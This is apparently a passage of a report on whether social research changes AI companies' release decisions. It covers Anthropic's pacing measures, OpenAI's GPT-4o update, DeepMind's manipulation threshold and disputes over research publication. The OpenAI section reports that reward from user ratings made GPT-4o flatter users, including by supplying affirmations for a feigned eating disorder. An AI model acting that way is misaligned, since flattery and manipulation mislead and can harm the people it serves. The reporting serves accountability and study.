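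Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Changing jobs is not improper, but trustees may find it harder to challenge managers they might later join.

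Anthropic's stock market listing in November has put the arrangement under more pressure. Some critics complained beforehand that the Trust, together with extra votes reportedly planned for the founders, would leave ordinary shareholders with little say. That could help social research, since shareholders may have less patience with a costly delay, but only if the trustees use their influence. The company's 2026 *Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the Trust, and an annual commentary would be a good place for trustees to name a decision they had changed or opposed.

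### The Economic Futures Research Fund

Anthropic also pays for research outside the company. In June 2026 it pledged $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) lists five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how people retrain or find new work, income support for people who lose their jobs, ways to give workers a share in AI's profits, and public investment in services and jobs.

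Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the whole fund might pay for between 7 and 40 projects. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million, because it found many small grants hard to manage in an earlier programme. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but people can't apply as individuals.

The grants are large enough to fund experiments that few academics could afford. In one possible experiment, another kind of "fire drill", a state would rapidly expand its best retraining programmes to see whether they still work when they serve many more people. Another would randomly assign some teams an AI system designed with their workers and others a system chosen by managers. This second experiment could help Anthropic design its products and help employers use them.

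The rest of the agenda mainly concerns what governments and employers should do about AI. An excellent study of unemployment insurance, for example, might help millions of people without giving Anthropic any reason to change Claude. Like the genome project's social research programme, the fund has plenty of money but no influence over the technical work.

In October the company announced a separate Public Benefit Fund, with an initial 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders agree. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might give money to charities or directly to groups of people. The fund could pay for remedies as well as research, but it would again address the effects of AI after companies had built the technology.

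### Slowing down the next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several measures that do affect capability research. He had argued for a slower pace in September. In a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to govern the pace of AI development and described what Anthropic had begun to do without them:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
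- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

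Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. He ruled out a security incident as the cause (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Social research had a small part in the wider argument. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks and linked to the Institute's economic scenarios. But neither of Amodei's main reasons for delaying this model was a finding about jobs, education or dependence on chatbots. The planned transfer to technical safety work involves more than 100 people, over three times the Institute's size at launch.

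Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland's model estimates how much later dangerous AI will arrive, and Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks.

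The shorter 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait in place as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model of future AI progress with very wide uncertainty.

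Two extra weeks would be enough for a survey of Anthropic's own staff, but not for a trial like the eight-week one in Sierra Leone. The wait also applies only to using a model in capability research, so it doesn't guarantee social researchers any time before customers get the model.

Outsiders have limited means of checking the measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal schedule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing at the front, and that the safety standards it encourages others to copy are still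 badly inadequate.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence about the financial cost of caution, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that OpenAI announced within hours that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

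### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's best-documented change followed a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the failure happened.

OpenAI trains its model updates partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well on several measures. For one update, the company added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new measure weakened the influence of existing measures that had limited flattery.

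The company then tested the update, though none of its standard tests measured flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in judging a model's behaviour also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite its testers' unease. Some of the results were embarrassing, and some were potentially harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating it. ChatGPT supplied them.

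Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had a whole section on avoiding flattery. OpenAI had also published a study with MIT on emotional reliance the month before, but it acknowledged that its work on the subject was not yet part of how it decided on releases. The researchers had access to the models and usage data and were free to publish, but they had no test that could delay a launch.

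After the withdrawal, OpenAI changed its release process. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if other metrics looked good. Later in 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

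These changes give social findings a direct route into OpenAI's release decisions, and few other companies have described such a route as clearly. But OpenAI made the changes in response to public complaints, after the earlier research had not been enough to prompt them. If OpenAI blocked a launch under the new rules, that would be stronger evidence than the rules alone that social findings affect its decisions.

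Users can also press a company to bring back a model it has withdrawn. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A company that measures success by what users ask for may find it hard to withdraw a product that some of them depend on.

### The teams OpenAI dissolved

In 2024 OpenAI broke up two teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI. In May it dissolved its Superalignment team, which did technical research on controlling very capable systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In October it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety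 staff had left within months, and that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its first launch.

Work can continue after a company disbands the team doing it. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, it moved the staff to other teams and put its economic researchers under Aaron Chatterji, its new chief economist. The economic researchers went on to produce the large study of ChatGPT use. Staff spread across a company may also influence its products more than a separate group that writes memos.

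Still, a separate team has someone whose job is to notice problems that no product team is responsible for. The Superalignment and AGI Readiness researchers could object to a plan together, and their leader could take the objection to senior managers, while a lone economist on a product team would need more courage to object.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind has the clearest published link between social research and a release rule. Its researchers produced the three-layer evaluation framework and a long report on the ethics of AI assistants, and they have studied how a chatbot might manipulate its users.

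DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, the company has to review whether its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model. The first version, in 2024, covered subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. In September 2025 DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and said the addition put its earlier research on manipulation into practice.

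A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. To test for this, evaluators have to study people as well as the model.

The threshold makes a social effect a possible reason to hold back a model, as a sociotechnical approach requires. But it is so high that a chatbot that made millions of people slightly more dependent or slightly worse informed might never reach it. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the threshold, so the rule didn't affect that release. The rule has changed what the company tests, but its effect on a launch will be clear only when a model reaches the threshold.

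Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training can make a model much more persuasive, so DeepMind should repeat the test after significant retraining as well as for each new model.

### Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft offers older examples of social research changing a product. In 2020 an outside study found that speech recognition systems from several companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft consulted a sociolinguist, an expert in how language varies between social groups, and set out to collect more varied recordings. In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw features that guessed people's emotions from their faces. It said that experts disagree about what emotions are, and that expressions mean different things across groups and places.

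Both decisions are easier to trace because they concerned narrow systems. A customer either can or can't buy software that labels a face "angry", but withdrawing one capability from a general language model is much harder.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. An executive told staff at the time that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

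The team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which produces pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by imitating their work, and had suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the suggestion. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool because of the team's concerns. It also said that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had put more people on this work across the company.

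Those statements could all be true. Microsoft might have made some changes, rejected the most expensive one, and moved ethics work closer to its products. But the designers lost the specialists they had been consulting just as the company was adding a powerful new technology to those products.

Microsoft continues to study the social effects of AI. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work, and found that those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. The researchers sensibly suggested designing tools that encourage people to check the answers, but their suggestion isn't evidence that Microsoft has changed Copilot.

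The table separates what each company has done from what it has said it hopes or plans to do.

| Company | Documented change | What prompted it | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back Mythos models for about four months | Their hacking ability and the need for safeguards | Let the Institute shape company decisions |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining and moved staff | Concerns about alignment and security | Try a 14-day wait before using new models in capability research |
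| OpenAI | Withdrew an update and revised its release process | Users' complaints | Block launches over bad behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Added a manipulation threshold | Its own research on manipulation | Review safeguards if a model reaches the threshold |
| Microsoft | Withdrew emotion recognition and sought more varied speech data | Doubts about the science, and an outside study | Put more responsible AI staff in product teams |

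### Who decides what gets published?

Social researchers who can't change a model may still be able to warn the public about it, unless their employer controls what they publish. The best-known dispute over such control began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, which Google was itself developing. The paper discussed the models' environmental impact, the biases they learn from their training data, and their ability to produce fluent text that misleads people.

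A manager asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and why, and said that if the company wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before it was due and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that colleagues often submitted papers at similarly short notice. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter supporting Gebru. In February 2021 the company fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. It also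 promised to improve how it reviewed research.

Dean may have been right that the paper omitted relevant studies. Reviewers often ask for a fuller account of earlier work, and authors usually add it. Asking them to withdraw a paper is a much stronger response, particularly when the paper criticises technology that their employer plans to sell. The paper was published in March 2021 anyway and became one of the most widely cited works on the subject.

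A similar argument arose at OpenAI in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable economic findings, such as estimates of how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, left that September and later joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of his team also left.

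Chatterji, who led the research, reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, a former political adviser known for managing crises. This put the people who measure job losses under an executive responsible for the company's reputation, though it doesn't prove that Lehane suppressed anything. Anthropic announced its Institute and its expanded policy team together but gave them separate leaders, which is a better arrangement in principle.

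OpenAI told WIRED that the economics team did rigorous work and also studied where AI might cause disruption. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but that, being responsible for the technology, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. This is a fair point about the company's duty to the public, but it doesn't explain why a company should withhold a finding until there is a solution, which governments might be better placed to find.

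The evidence that OpenAI has a general policy of hiding bad news is also mixed. Weeks after Cunningham left, the company published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. It therefore did not suppress every unflattering number, although it was already facing a lawsuit on the subject when it released these.

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, took a more moderate position when he resigned in 2024. He had helped write OpenAI's rules and accepted that a company could reasonably restrict some publications, but he said the limits had become too much for him. Some restrictions protect users' privacy or keep dangerous details from attackers.

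Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published result is correct. If a company runs ten studies of AI at work and publishes the six with encouraging results but not the four with worrying ones, outsiders will get the wrong impression. Companies could reduce this problem by publicly registering each major study before they know the result, as medical researchers do with trials, so that readers would notice if a study went unpublished.

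### The argument for research by insiders

Anthropic responds to calls for fully independent social research by saying that outsiders can't see enough. It has long argued that useful safety research requires close contact with the most advanced models, and it applies the same reasoning to research on society. Its staff use new models before anyone else and can watch their own jobs change. They also have usage records that the company can't simply hand over.

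Access to internal data and unreleased models is a good argument for having social researchers inside an AI company. Wilmers and colleagues could connect the use of AI agents with output and hiring only because they had Anthropic's internal data. An academic who waited for a model's public release would have started months later. If AI research keeps accelerating, that disadvantage will grow.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to rely on insiders alone, because in two cases insiders had the information they needed but not the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff had the GPT-4o update before anyone else, and some noticed that something was wrong, but OpenAI withdrew it only after users complained. Google's researchers saw the risks of large language models early but then lost control over when they could speak about them.

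Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could solve part of this problem. Amodei wants the law to require companies to admit these "embedded evaluators" and give them roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. They check the company's safety practices and risk controls. They could also check its social research, for instance by comparing what its economists found with what it published.

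An outside evaluator working at OpenAI in April 2025 could have read the testers' comments about GPT-4o and asked why the launch was going ahead. OpenAI might have launched it anyway, but the evaluator would have known that the company had been warned.
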